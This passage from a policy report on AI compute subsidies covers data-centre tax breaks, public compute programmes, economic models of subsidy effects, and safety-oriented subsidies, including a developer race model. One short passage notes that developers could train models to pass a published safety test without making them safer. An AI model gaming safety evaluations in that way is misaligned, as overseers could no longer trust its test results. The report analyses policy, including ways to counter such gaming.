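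If the products are unrelated, the best home subsidy for research that lowers production costs is 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × (1 − *b*)) of the research cost. Even without a network effect (*b* = 0), the best subsidy is a third, because a firm with market power sells too little. It rises to half if *b* is 0.5. When the products compete, the outcome depends on both *b* and *m*, and Hashimzade and Sun compare it with a market in which neither government intervenes.

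| Network effect | Relationship between the products | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Moderate or close substitutes | The home country gains, but the foreign country loses more |
| Stronger | Moderate substitutes | The home country gains more than the foreign country loses |
| Strong | Weak substitutes or complements | Both countries can gain |

If the products are substitutes, both countries gain only when the home government subsidises imports, but if they are complements, both can gain even with an import tax. The benefits are larger when governments support research into better products than when they support cheaper production.

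A tariff on Taiwanese chips to help Intel fits these conditions poorly. Factories that compete to make the same kinds of processor are close substitutes, and customers gain little when others choose the same factory. American processors and Korean memory fit the conditions better, since each makes the other more valuable. The model's emphasis on better products also suggests a stronger case for the research money Commerce cancelled than for some of the factory subsidies it kept.

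Hashimzade and Sun chose their numbers to illustrate possible outcomes, not to match the chip industry. Their model also leaves out foreign customers and national security. A government could therefore accept a loss in the model in exchange for a safer chip supply, but it would have to show that the factory makes the supply safer.

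## Who gains from subsidised data centres and computing time?

Governments subsidise the buildings and electricity that AI chips need, as well as the people who use the chips. Tax breaks, land and cheap power lower the cost of data centres, most of which belong to hyperscalers. Grants of computing time go to universities and startups that would otherwise have to rent it. In both cases, the official recipient may pass much of the money on to someone else.

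### What governments give to data centres

The most common support in the United States is an exemption from sales tax. Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026) counts 38 states that offer data centres tax incentives. Where the sales tax is 7 percent, an exempt company saves $70 million on $1 billion of servers, and saves again when it replaces them a few years later. Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, reports that losing the exemption could add about 7 percent to equipment costs.

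States usually ask for a minimum investment and some jobs in return. Virginia generally requires $150 million and 50 jobs, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). In Georgia's larger counties the minimums are $250 million and 25 jobs, which works out to $10 million of investment per job. The job requirements are low because a finished data centre needs few staff.

Many cities and counties also reduce property taxes, and the federal government offers land and loans. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres and power plants. In November it lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity. Congress restored a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in its first year, which postpones a large part of the hyperscalers' taxes.

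A utility's other customers can end up subsidising a data centre's electricity without the subsidy appearing in any budget. Suppose a utility spends $3 billion on a power plant for a data centre and plans to recover the money evenly over 30 years. If the data centre closes after ten, the other customers may have to pay the remaining $2 billion. Swartz (2026) reports in *Kemp joins Trump effort to shield consumers from data center power costs* that seven technology companies have promised the White House to cover electricity costs in the areas where they build. More than 220 governors, utilities and companies have joined the effort. Such a promise protects households only if regulators turn it into contracts that require minimum payments even after a data centre closes.

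### What Georgia got for $474 million

Georgia's sales tax exemption for data centres is one of the best documented. According to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), the state gave up $474.2 million in the 2025 fiscal year. At the state rate of 4 percent, that is the tax on nearly $12 billion of purchases. The figure excludes the sales tax that cities and counties also lost on these purchases.

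*Tax Incentive Evaluation*, by Justice and Shepherd (2025) of the University of Georgia, estimates that the exemption caused 30 percent of the state's data-centre construction and that the other 70 percent would have happened anyway. An evaluation in 2022 had put the share caused by the exemption at 90 percent, but it had no tax records and borrowed the figure from a study for Virginia's legislature. The 2025 evaluation used state records on 34 data centres that had used the exemption or applied for it, and a commercial database covering all 50 states. Its statistical model also allows for competing exemptions in neighbouring states, which make Georgia's less effective. The model cannot include everything that affects a company's choice of site, so 30 percent is a rough figure, but the evidence for it is much better than the evidence for the earlier estimate.

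| Georgia's data-centre exemption, fiscal year 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| State tax revenue forgone | $474.2 million |
| New state tax revenue from the activity it caused | $41.5 million |
| Construction jobs it caused | 8,505 |
| Jobs in running data centres it caused | 1,641 |

The auditors first published much higher job numbers, 28,350 in construction and 5,471 in operations. GPB (2026) reports that they corrected these in January without explaining the error. The new numbers are almost exactly 30 percent of the old ones, so the first version apparently credited the exemption with every data centre in the state.

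Georgia recovered about 9 cents of each dollar it gave up. Its net cost was $433 million, or roughly $43,000 for each job that year. Most of these jobs end when construction ends. The cost was about $264,000 per job if only the jobs running data centres are counted.

This calculation overstates the state's loss in one respect, because a data centre that came only for the exemption would otherwise have gone elsewhere and paid Georgia nothing. If the 30 percent share also applies to exempt purchases, the state lost only the tax on the other 70 percent, about $332 million. Subtracting the new revenue leaves a net loss of about $290 million.

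Justice and Shepherd also report a result that favours the exemption. They calculate that each dollar forgone between 2018 and 2030 adds $2.86 to the state's economy, while a dollar collected and spent on public services would add $1.32. But these numbers measure economic activity, not benefit. An electrician's wages count in full even if the electrician would otherwise have worked on another site, and a school is worth more than the wages of the people who build it.

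Counties do better than the state. The evaluation describes a typical complex of three buildings near Atlanta, worth more than $2 billion, that would normally owe $33.6 million in property tax. Local governments waive $5.9 million of that and collect the rest. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres provide 40 percent of tax revenue, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*. When a state gives up sales tax to attract a data centre, part of the benefit therefore goes to the host county, which helps explain why some local officials want data centres that cost the state money.

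The cost is growing, and Justice and Shepherd expect Georgia to forgo $867 million in 2030. AJC's *DATA SURGE* (2026) reports that Governor Brian Kemp vetoed a suspension of the exemption in 2024, and it now runs until the end of 2031. Tagami (2026), in *Computer equipment tax break yields little return for Georgia*, describes a second exemption, for companies that spend at least $15 million a year on computer equipment. It expires in 2028, but if legislators extended it, data centres would switch to it when their own ran out. The second exemption looks even worse value. State evaluators expect it to cost $144.6 million in 2026 and support 484 jobs, or about $299,000 of forgone tax per job.

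### Moving data centres from one state to another

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune. Companies investing on this scale do not need Georgia's help to buy servers. But they may choose between two equally good sites based on a saving of a few percent, so the exemptions probably affect where companies build much more than whether they build.

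If so, much of the construction that Georgia gained would otherwise have gone to other states. Suppose two states would each attract five data centres without an exemption. If one state offers an exemption, it gets seven and its neighbour gets three. If both do, each is back to five and neither collects the tax. The share of investment caused by the exemptions nationwide is therefore probably well below 30 percent, and could be close to zero in a year when the supply of chips limits construction.

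The direct gains go to few companies. The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group, reports that five companies received 82 percent of the benefit from Virginia's tax exemption in 2023. Competition may force them to pass some of the benefit on to cloud customers, but most of those customers are outside the state that gave up the revenue. Owners of land with a good power connection can also gain, because the exemption lets a data-centre company pay more for the site.

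An exemption also has no budget, so its cost rises with the companies' spending, and legislators never vote on the amount. Texas expected to lose at most $14 million per two-year budget, but it now projects a loss of more than $3 billion for 2028 and 2029 (Gainey 2026, *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state*). Ohio projected a loss of $136 million but lost $1.6 billion, according to Collins. Fourteen states do not disclose their losses, according to a study by the watchdog Good Jobs First, reported in States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026).

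States do not always check that companies meet the conditions of their subsidies. Cobler (2026), in *Audits lag for Texas data centers getting sales tax break*, found that Texas had audited 20 of 138 qualifying data centres and that six of those audited had broken the conditions.

The National Taxpayers Union (NTU), which campaigns for lower taxes, argues that tax exemptions for data centres are not subsidies, because states almost always exempt business equipment. Such exemptions make economic sense because a sales tax should fall once, on the final consumer. If a state taxes a server and then also taxes what a business sells with it, the customer pays tax on tax. But many states do tax much of what businesses buy, such as office furniture, and do not tax cloud services, so an exempt server may go untaxed at both stages. A neutral rule would also exempt a small company's servers, whereas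 Georgia's exemption requires at least $25 million of investment even in its smallest counties.

Public anger about electricity bills has made the exemptions much less popular. Legislators in at least 25 states proposed restrictions in 2026, according to CBPP, a left-leaning budget research group. Eight states passed them, and only Maine repealed all its data-centre tax subsidies. Arizona has put a three-year pause on new incentives, according to the law firm Vorys. Ohio stopped considering new applications in May (Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026)). In Washington State, the governor wants to end the last exemption for new data centres. Ending it would help raise more than $25 million a year, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*.

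Some governors have gone further and restricted construction. Bluestein (2026), in *How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia’s data center future*, lists a one-year moratorium on very large sites in New York, a pause on approvals in Texas and new limits in Pennsylvania. Virginia took a milder approach, keeping its tax exemption, worth more than $1 billion a year, but introducing the country's first statewide tax on data centres' electricity use (Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). If the concern is strain on the grid, a charge on electricity addresses it more directly than a moratorium, much as a charge on chip exports can work better than a ban. Combining the charge with a tax break on servers makes less sense, since the state then encourages and discourages the same investment.

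### Computing time for researchers and startups

A university that wants to study a large model has to compete for chips with companies that can pay far more. Several governments give such users computing time or pay part of the bill. The table compares five programmes, based mostly on what their organisers reported in 2025.

| Programme | Capacity | Price to the user | Who can apply | Use and waiting time |
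|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot | Shares of federal supercomputers, plus cloud credits donated by companies | Free | US researchers and teachers, and some startups with federal grants | More than 400 research teams by September 2025; first awards came over three months after applications opened |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and about 1,000 Intel chips in Cambridge | Free | UK researchers and smaller companies | Smallest awards cover up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months |
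| European Union's AI factories | Shared supercomputers linked to 19 sites | Free for smaller companies' research and innovation | European startups, smaller companies and researchers | Target of two working days for the smallest requests and four for medium ones |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 chips | About 65 rupees ($0.75) per chip-hour | Indian startups, researchers, students and public bodies | One startup, Sarvam, received 4,096 chips for six months |
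| Chinese cities' computing vouchers | Whatever local data centres offer | Up to 30 percent off in Beijing and 50 percent in Shenzhen | Mainly local AI companies | Many new data centres stood partly idle in early 2025 |

The American programme is much smaller than its designers intended. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years. The pilot that began a year later relied on existing machines and donations, including $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. In September 2025 the National Science Foundation offered up to $35 million for a centre to run a longer-term programme.

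Britain bought its own supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025. The government plans to expand the national computing resource twentyfold by 2030. For now, most users get small amounts of computing time. An award of 10,000 chip-hours is about 14 chips running for a month, which is enough to test or adapt a model but not to train a large one.

The European Commission built its AI factories around publicly funded supercomputers, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. The Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. If its chips matched the H100, a gigafactory would have a third of the computing power of the world's largest data centre in mid-2025, and newer chips would give it more. The largest private sites will be far ahead by the time the first gigafactory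 opens, so the gigafactories seem more likely to serve European companies' ordinary needs than to put Europe at the frontier of AI.

India soon passed its target of 10,000 chips. It pays up to 40 percent of an approved user's bill, and the user pays the rest to a private provider. Sarvam's allocation for building an Indian language model came with a subsidy of about 990 million rupees ($11 million) and took up more than a tenth of the programme's chips, so one large award can leave much less for everyone else.

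The Chinese schemes offer high subsidy rates but have small budgets. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) puts Beijing's budget at 100 million yuan a year and Shenzhen's at 500 million. If every user received the maximum rate, Shenzhen's money would support 1 billion yuan of computing, or about $140 million. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that as much as 80 percent of China's new computing capacity was unused. Investors had built many of the data centres in the wrong places or with unsuitable chips.

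Who gains from a computing voucher depends partly on whether there is idle capacity. In a shortage, much of the money goes into higher prices, but when chips are idle, the voucher can increase their use without raising the price. The same scheme could therefore succeed in a Chinese city with idle data centres and fail in an American city where customers are already waiting for computing time.

Free computing time has to be rationed by something other than price, usually a committee or a queue. A committee can favour research whose results everyone can use. But applicants have little reason to ask for less than they might need, and a three-month wait is long in a field where models change several times a year. India's small charge discourages waste, though it also excludes students with no budget. A programme could give small awards free on demand and charge part of the cost of large ones.

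### Public machines or cloud credits?

A government can own the computers or give users credits to spend with private clouds. Isambard-AI shows what ownership can cost. The British government put £225 million into it. If all 5,448 chips ran without interruption for five years, that would come to:

£225 million ÷ (5,448 × 8,760 × 5) = £0.94 per chip-hour.

At half that use, the cost doubles to £1.89. Electricity and staff may add to both figures. Ownership is therefore cheap only if the machine is busy. It also gives the operator control over security and access, and no supplier can suddenly raise the rent. But a public machine takes years to plan and buy, and its chips soon become outdated.

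Credits work within days, let each user choose the newest or most suitable chip, and are easier to end. But a researcher who has built everything on one company's cloud may find it hard to leave when the credits run out. This is the main reason people object that credits strengthen the hyperscalers, because public money brings these companies customers and trains students to use their tools. Donated credits raise the same concern, and a donor can value them at list price even if the spare capacity costs it much less to provide.

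The objection applies less to India's version. The government invited many providers to bid and paid mostly Indian cloud companies, so the subsidy also helped rivals of Amazon and Microsoft. Contract design matters more here than the choice between credits and ownership. A programme can require suppliers to let users move their data and software elsewhere at no charge, and can divide purchases among several companies.

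A government that owns the machine still depends on the companies that sell it chips. The AI Now Institute points out that Nvidia coined the term "sovereign AI" for countries' ability to produce their own AI, and that it profits when they try. Much of what a government saves by avoiding a cloud company's margin may go to Nvidia instead.

A public machine is usually the better choice for steady work that needs thousands of connected chips, if managers can keep it busy. Credits suit short projects, unusual hardware and sudden surges in demand. Most countries that can afford a public machine will probably want both.

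### Access for poorer countries

These programmes do little for researchers in countries that cannot afford their own. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only about 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. The United Nations Development Programme has cited an estimate that only 5 percent of Africa's AI practitioners have the computing power they need.

A UN advisory body proposed a global fund for AI in 2024 to help pay for computing power, data and training in such countries. A 2025 report by the UN Secretary-General suggested an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion from voluntary contributions. If the fund spent $1 billion renting chips at $2 an hour, it would get 500 million chip-hours, or about 57,000 chips running for a year. That sum is tiny beside the hyperscalers' spending, but it would buy many times the computing power that most African universities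 have now.

Contributors would face the same choice between machines and credits. A data centre in Nairobi or Dakar would build local skills, but it needs reliable electricity, and backup generators could use up much of the grant. Credits for machines abroad would reach more people sooner. Rich countries could also open their existing public machines to foreign researchers at little cost, for instance during unbooked hours. However, recipients using machines remotely would depend on another government's permission, and that government's export rules may change.

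A general fund would also have to avoid paying for computing that users do not need. Many researchers in poorer countries lack data in local languages or people to prepare it, and computing time is of little use without them. The same problem matters for subsidies in rich countries.

### When do consumers get the benefit?

Qian and colleagues analyse a market in which one company provides a general AI model and two competing firms adapt it, for example into assistants for lawyers. The firms do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on their own data. Each unit of data improves a firm's product by one unit. The firm pays to prepare the data and the provider pays for the computing. Both costs rise with the square of the amount of data:

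computing cost = *c*<sub>F</sub> × data², and preparation cost = *c*<sub>V</sub> × data².

The provider first sets a price for fine-tuning and a price per query. The firms then choose how much data to use, see each other's quality, and set their own prices. Consumers buy more of a product if it is cheaper or better.

Suppose the government now pays a fraction of the provider's computing cost. The provider lowers its fine-tuning price, the firms use more data, and their products improve. Consumers always gain in the model, but Qian and colleagues call the subsidy cost-effective only if consumers gain more than the government spends. This requires *c*<sub>F</sub> + 2*c*<sub>V</sub> to be below a certain limit and the subsidy rate not to be too high.

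The cost of preparing data explains much of the result. The legal publisher Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours preparing 30,000 questions for fine-tuning, or eight minutes each. A firm with such costs will not use much more data because chips are cheaper, so the subsidy does little to improve quality. If computing is very expensive, the provider's price stays high even after the subsidy, and firms again do little extra fine-tuning. A very generous subsidy, however, encourages so much fine-tuning that the government's bill grows faster than the benefit to consumers.

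If the two firms sell to separate groups of customers, the formulas become simple enough to solve by hand, and the limit on *c*<sub>F</sub> + 2*c*<sub>V</sub> is 1. The table shows the gains from each $100 of subsidy for two invented sets of costs. In the low-cost case, *c*<sub>F</sub> is 0.2 and *c*<sub>V</sub> is 0.3, so *c*<sub>F</sub> + 2*c*<sub>V</sub> is 0.8. In the high-cost case, they are 0.8 and 0.6, so it is 2.

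| Costs | Share of computing cost subsidised | Gain to consumers | Gain to the model provider | Gain to the two firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | $118 | $83 | $31 |
| Low | 50% | $103 | $67 | $28 |
| Low | 75% | $88 | $50 | $25 |
| High | 25% | $59 | $87 | $44 |

The subsidy fails the test in the last two rows because consumers gain less than $100, although the total gain exceeds $100 in every row. The provider and the firms both have market power, so they do too little fine-tuning without a subsidy, and the subsidy partly corrects this. Qian and colleagues leave profits out of their test. A government might reasonably count them if the companies and their shareholders are domestic, but it would not have that reason to count a foreign provider's profits.

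These gains also depend on the provider being able to buy more computing at a predictable cost, which is unlikely in a shortage. Researchers could test the model in Chinese cities, which introduced vouchers at different times and rates. If the model is right, firms that already have clean data should respond most, fine-tuning should become cheaper, and each extra yuan of subsidy should have less effect at higher voucher rates.

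Qian and colleagues also find that a subsidy can become cost-effective as computing gets cheaper, but political demand for subsidies is usually strongest when chips are expensive. In their model, policies that strengthen competition on quality, for instance by stopping false claims about AI products, always benefit consumers and require no subsidy.

### When a developer raises its price by more than the subsidy

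*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that a subsidy can even leave its recipient worse off. Its economic model, revised in November 2026, has two periods. An established developer sets a fee for its AI model and decides how much technical information to publish. A second company, the deployer, adapts the AI model for its users and learns how to work with it. In the second period a rival developer arrives, and the deployer can switch.

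The established developer can keep the deployer by charging a low fee at first, so that the deployer uses the model heavily and gains experience that would be less useful with a rival's model. Or it can charge a high fee and publish less, because published information also makes the rival's model easier to adopt.

An example with invented numbers shows how a subsidy can change this choice. Suppose the developer charges $4 per unit of use to build up the deployer's experience, although it could earn more in the short run by charging $6. The government then pays the deployer $1 per unit. Because the deployer now wants to use more at any given fee, a high fee becomes more profitable. The developer may raise its fee to $6.50 and publish less to discourage switching. The deployer then pays $5.50 after the subsidy, up from $4, and finds the model harder to adapt. Xu and colleagues show that welfare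 can then fall even before counting the cost to taxpayers.

A small subsidy can also have the opposite effect if the developer already charges a high fee and restricts information. It may persuade the developer to publish everything, take the larger profit now and let the deployer switch later. Both developers, the deployer and consumers then gain. The effect therefore depends on the developer's strategy before the subsidy, which officials may not know.

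The bad outcome requires a developer with enough market power to change its terms in response to a subsidy. A small local programme is unlikely to prompt such a change. A developer that sells worldwide at published prices, for example, will not change them because Shenzhen offers vouchers. A change is more plausible under a large national scheme, or where companies negotiate prices privately. The bad outcome also requires that the experience a deployer gains be hard to transfer to another model, so tools that make switching easier would make it less likely.

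Researchers could test the prediction by comparing the fees and published information for subsidised models with those for similar unsubsidised ones, before and after a scheme begins. They would need the prices customers pay after discounts. A government can reduce the risk by agreeing a price before it announces the subsidy, and by letting recipients spend the money on any suitable model, including ones they can download and run themselves.

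### Does public money mainly serve the dominant firms?

The AI Now Institute argues more broadly that government investment, subsidies and export controls serve the interests of dominant AI firms, and that talk of a race with China makes this support look like national security. This talk also protects the firms from regulation, because politicians can present any restriction as helping China. The institute cites Stargate, a $500 billion private data-centre venture that President Trump announced in January 2025, as arguably strengthening a group of American companies that already dominate the market.

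The record of state tax exemptions largely supports this view. The exemptions give money to some of the world's richest companies for investments they would mostly have made anyway. AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Limit Corporate Tax Exemptions* recommends excluding data centres from state and local tax breaks and praises Minnesota for ending its exemption on their electricity. A single state that repealed its exemptions would lose some investment, but if it charges data centres for the power and roads they need, it has little reason to regret losing those that will not pay these charges.

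The criticism fits export controls less well. The institute itself calls them a double-edged sword for the industry, since they close off a large market to Nvidia and have angered Oracle. Nvidia has spent years fighting the controls, so they are hard to explain as a favour to the company, although American cloud companies may gain from having fewer foreign rivals.

Public computing time is easier to defend than tax breaks. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and without public programmes almost everyone else would have to use it on their terms. Free computing time may earn Nvidia or Microsoft some money, but it can also support research that neither company would have funded, including research critical of them. The strength of this defence depends on who receives the time and what they do with it. Programmes could make that easy to check by publishing each large award,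 its supplier and its results.

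## Can subsidies be steered toward safer and more useful AI?

Most of the subsidies described so far make compute cheaper regardless of how the recipient uses it. A government could instead favour uses that make AI less dangerous or that benefit people who do not pay for them. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) proposes that governments try to influence which technologies arrive first, because some reduce the risks of others or can replace them at lower risk. Governments already do this in climate policy when they subsidise solar power to replace coal.

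Governments can use subsidies to speed up technologies that reduce risk, in addition to using export controls to delay risky ones. For AI, the subsidized technologies might include tests that show whether a model deceives its users, and software that repairs security flaws before attackers find them. A narrow model that predicts protein shapes might also replace a more dangerous general model in some medical research.

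A grant can be valuable even if it only speeds up technology that companies would eventually have built anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems that help people design pathogens become common in 2029, and cheap equipment for detecting outbreaks arrives in 2032. In each year between, there is a 1 percent chance of an epidemic costing $1 trillion that the equipment would have prevented. A grant that brings the equipment forward by a year would then avoid an expected loss of $10 billion.

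The principle works only if officials can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Many technologies also have good and bad uses. Software that finds security flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, so its effect on risk depends partly on who gets it first.

### Paying for what the market undersupplies

One of the clearest recent examples is in cyberdefence. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest, ending in August 2025, for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. AI companies donated access to their models, and the finalists agreed to publish their systems as open-source software. Hospitals and small companies can therefore use the tools for free, but attackers can use them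 too.

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million for safety research. It gives researchers cash grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon provides cloud computing credits. The case for publicly funding this research is strong because published safety methods are a public good.

The European Union supports health and environmental research through RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. ERA Portal Austria (2025) reports that the €107 million pilot is meant to give scientists dedicated access to the planned AI gigafactories. The market failure is less obvious in health than in safety research, since a company that uses AI to discover a profitable drug can pay for its own chips. Public compute would add more in areas with few paying customers, such as outbreak detection or research on diseases that mostly affect poor countries.

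### How cheap compute affects a race between developers

Developers of frontier AI do some safety research themselves, so a government might hope that cheaper compute would lead them to do more. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine this with a model of a race. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance: *p* = *B* × *X*<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

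safety: *s* = *A* × *X*<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> × *p*<sup>−θ</sup>

*X*<sub>p</sub> and *X*<sub>s</sub> are the amounts of compute for each purpose, and *A* and *B* measure how productively the developer uses them. The exponents α and β determine how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

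A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. Its safety, *s*, is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance that it does not. The winner earns a fixed prize if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and every developer bears a cost.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and each developer uses four times as much compute for both purposes. Safety is then multiplied by:

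4<sup>α − θβ</sup> = 4<sup>0.5 − 0.5θ</sup>.

The table shows the result for two developers that each start with *s* = 9. The chance that neither causes a disaster is 81 percent at first.

| θ | Effect of four times the compute on *s* | New chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Multiplied by 1.4 | 86% |
| 1 | No change | 81% |
| 2 | Halved | 67% |

This calculation keeps the division between safety and performance fixed, but real developers would adjust it. Jensen and colleagues therefore used a computer to find the choices that no developer would want to change. The direction of the effect stayed the same. If developers are identical, more expensive compute raises safety only when θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. Above that value, a general subsidy makes a disaster more likely, and a tax on compute makes it less likely. Below it, the effects reverse.

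Nobody has a good estimate of θ for dangerous AI systems. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 finding that models trained to be both helpful and harmless improved with size about as well as models trained only to be helpful. That suggests a fairly low θ, but the tests measured harmful answers from chatbots, not disasters. Officials who subsidise compute for every developer therefore do not know whether the subsidies reduce the danger or increase it.

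### Why helping the safer developer can backfire

In the model, subsidising only the most careful developer works if the subsidy is large enough, because a developer that is far ahead gains little from improving its performance further. Suppose two developers are level, so each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one doubles its performance, its chance rises to 67 percent, so it has a strong reason to put compute into performance. But a developer whose performance is already 19 times its rival's has a 95 percent chance, and doubling its performance would add only about 2 points. It can use its cheap compute for safety instead.

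A modest subsidy leaves the race close. The recipient uses part of the extra compute to get ahead, and if θ is 2, it must quadruple its safety compute to offset each doubling of performance compute. The rival may put less into safety to keep up. Together, these effects can raise the risk of disaster, even if the recipient was somewhat more careful to begin with.

Which developer to subsidise also depends on why some are more careful than others. Jensen and colleagues mostly study developers that differ in how difficult they believe safety to be. If one developer thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise its more worried competitor. This is not reliably true if any developer can cause a disaster, because the subsidy does not make the careless one safer. When developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is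 often better to subsidise the less worried one. That developer is under less pressure to neglect safety once it is ahead, while its more worried rival does not neglect safety much even when behind.

The best choice also depends on the developers' skill. When θ is high, subsidizing the developer that gets more performance from the same compute tends to be better than subsidizing its rival. But Jensen and colleagues found cases with a very high θ in which giving no subsidy was best.

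These results are suggestive rather than precise. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims at many combinations of values but did not prove them mathematically. In the model, compute is the only input, developers know one another's abilities, and none can enter or leave the race. The prize also doesn't depend on how good the winning system is. If better performance brought extra rewards, a developer far ahead would still have a reason to neglect safety, and even a very large subsidy might not prevent a disaster.

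Using a very large subsidy as the remedy has drawbacks that the model leaves out. It would create a dominant company that could charge high prices and would have considerable political influence. The subsidy would have to discourage both foreign and domestic rivals, which few governments could afford.

Paying only for safety work is cheaper, but a developer can get around the restriction. Suppose it uses 10,000 chips for safety and 90,000 for performance, and the government lends it 5,000 more for safety. If the developer then moves 5,000 of its own chips from safety to performance, its safety compute is unchanged and its performance compute rises by 5.6 percent. With θ at 2 and β at 0.5, *s* falls by about 5 percent. A university or testing institute outside the race has no such incentive, so it is usually a better recipient. For developers, Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts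 that offer cheap compute in return for a promised level of safety.

### What a government can ask for in return

Economists call such promises conditionality. Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, use the term for behaviour that the payment does not already reward. For example, requiring exporters to train their workers would be a condition on an export subsidy, but requiring them to export more would not, since the subsidy normally has that effect anyway. They group conditions by what they require of the company, and each type could apply to subsidised compute.

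| Type of condition | Existing example | Possible version for compute | How a recipient might weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | AstraZeneca sold its Covid vaccine at cost during the pandemic | Publish a safety tool, or license it at a fair price | Publish an incomplete version |
| Conduct | German borrowers had to meet an energy standard for buildings | Let outsiders test a model before its release | Give testers too little time |
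| Profit sharing | Israeli companies pay royalties on products that grants helped develop | Pay royalties on products built with free compute | Earn the revenue from a different product |
| Reinvestment | Oxford University promised to put later vaccine royalties into medical research | Spend part of the profits on safety research | Relabel existing research as safety work |

The CHIPS Act uses several of these types, including profit sharing. Israel's royalties start at 3 percent of sales and continue until the company has repaid the grant with interest. The company owes nothing if its product fails, but it may have to repay up to three times the grant if it moves production abroad. Mazzucato and Rodrik cite a study that found each extra dollar of Israeli research subsidy eventually led companies to spend 41 cents more of their own money. That is good evidence for the subsidies, but it does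 not show how much the royalty condition contributed.

Mazzucato and Rodrik warn that too many detailed requirements can stifle innovation. They prefer to set a clear goal and leave open how to reach it, as in the American Moon landing programme. An AI programme could likewise set a goal of fewer successful attacks on hospital computers without specifying which model to use. Negotiating good conditions also requires officials who know the industry well but remain independent of it, which the sociologist Peter Evans called "embedded autonomy". This is harder in AI because many of the people who know enough work for the companies seeking subsidies.

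### Paying for results

Germany's public bank KfW lent money for energy-efficient buildings and cancelled part of the debt only after an expert certified that the finished building met the standard. The most efficient renovations could have 40 percent of the loan cancelled. An external analysis estimated that the government got back about four euros for every euro it spent, but this included taxes on construction that might have happened anyway. The scheme was also hard to budget for. In 2022 KfW temporarily stopped taking applications because demand had exceeded the available money by more than €5 billion.

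Paying for results would be harder with AI safety than with insulation, because it is harder to check whether a model is safe than whether a wall is well insulated. Developers could train their models to pass a published test without making them safer in other situations. An independent tester could make this harder by keeping some questions secret and changing them regularly. Payment for results works better for narrower tasks, such as repairing a known security flaw, where others can check the repair.

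A prize rewards the best result and lets competitors choose their own methods. But for a team that would spend $2 million and has a one-in-ten chance of winning, entering is worthwhile only if the prize is at least $20 million, and the team has to raise the $2 million beforehand. DARPA reduced this problem by paying seven small companies $1 million each to take part and by giving each finalist $2 million one year before the final.

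Two European contests select AI developers for public support. In *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, invited applications for up to ten places. It offers each team up to €25 million over several stages and drops some teams after each one. It plans to help up to three winners raise as much as €1 billion each from late 2028. The European Commission's *Commission launches Frontier AI Grand Challenge* describes a contest to select a single proposal to train a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters, with an emphasis on access to computing infrastructure. Both contests mainly reward capability, so by themselves they do little to advance safety ahead of performance.

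A purchase commitment promises a developer a buyer in advance. In 2020 the British government ordered 100 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked. It agreed not to seek a refund if the vaccine failed, so the public carried most of the risk. A government can also promise to pay only for a product that passes a test, which leaves more risk with the company. For example, it might agree to buy software for 1,000 hospitals at $50,000 each if the software stops a specified share of simulated attacks. The developer would know that passing the test meant $50 million in sales, and the government would pay nothing if the software failed.

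This approach does not always require a new subsidy. The IMF's *Policy with a Purpose* (2024) puts public purchasing worldwide at about $13 trillion a year. Governments already buy AI systems for offices, hospitals and armed forces, and could demand better safety evidence from suppliers. This would influence developers only if the contracts were worth enough to them, so several governments might need to agree on a standard.

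### Cash or computing time?

Economists usually expect recipients to value cash more than a gift in kind, because cash lets them choose what to buy. Giving computing time instead may better ensure that public money supports computing, depending on what the recipient would have bought anyway.

Suppose a laboratory already spends $400,000 a year on compute and is given another $300,000 worth. It can then spend $300,000 of its own money on something else, so the gift works almost exactly like cash. A university group that spends only $20,000 on compute can free up at most $20,000 if it receives the same gift. It will use more compute than it would have chosen to buy with cash, even if another researcher or a better dataset would help more.

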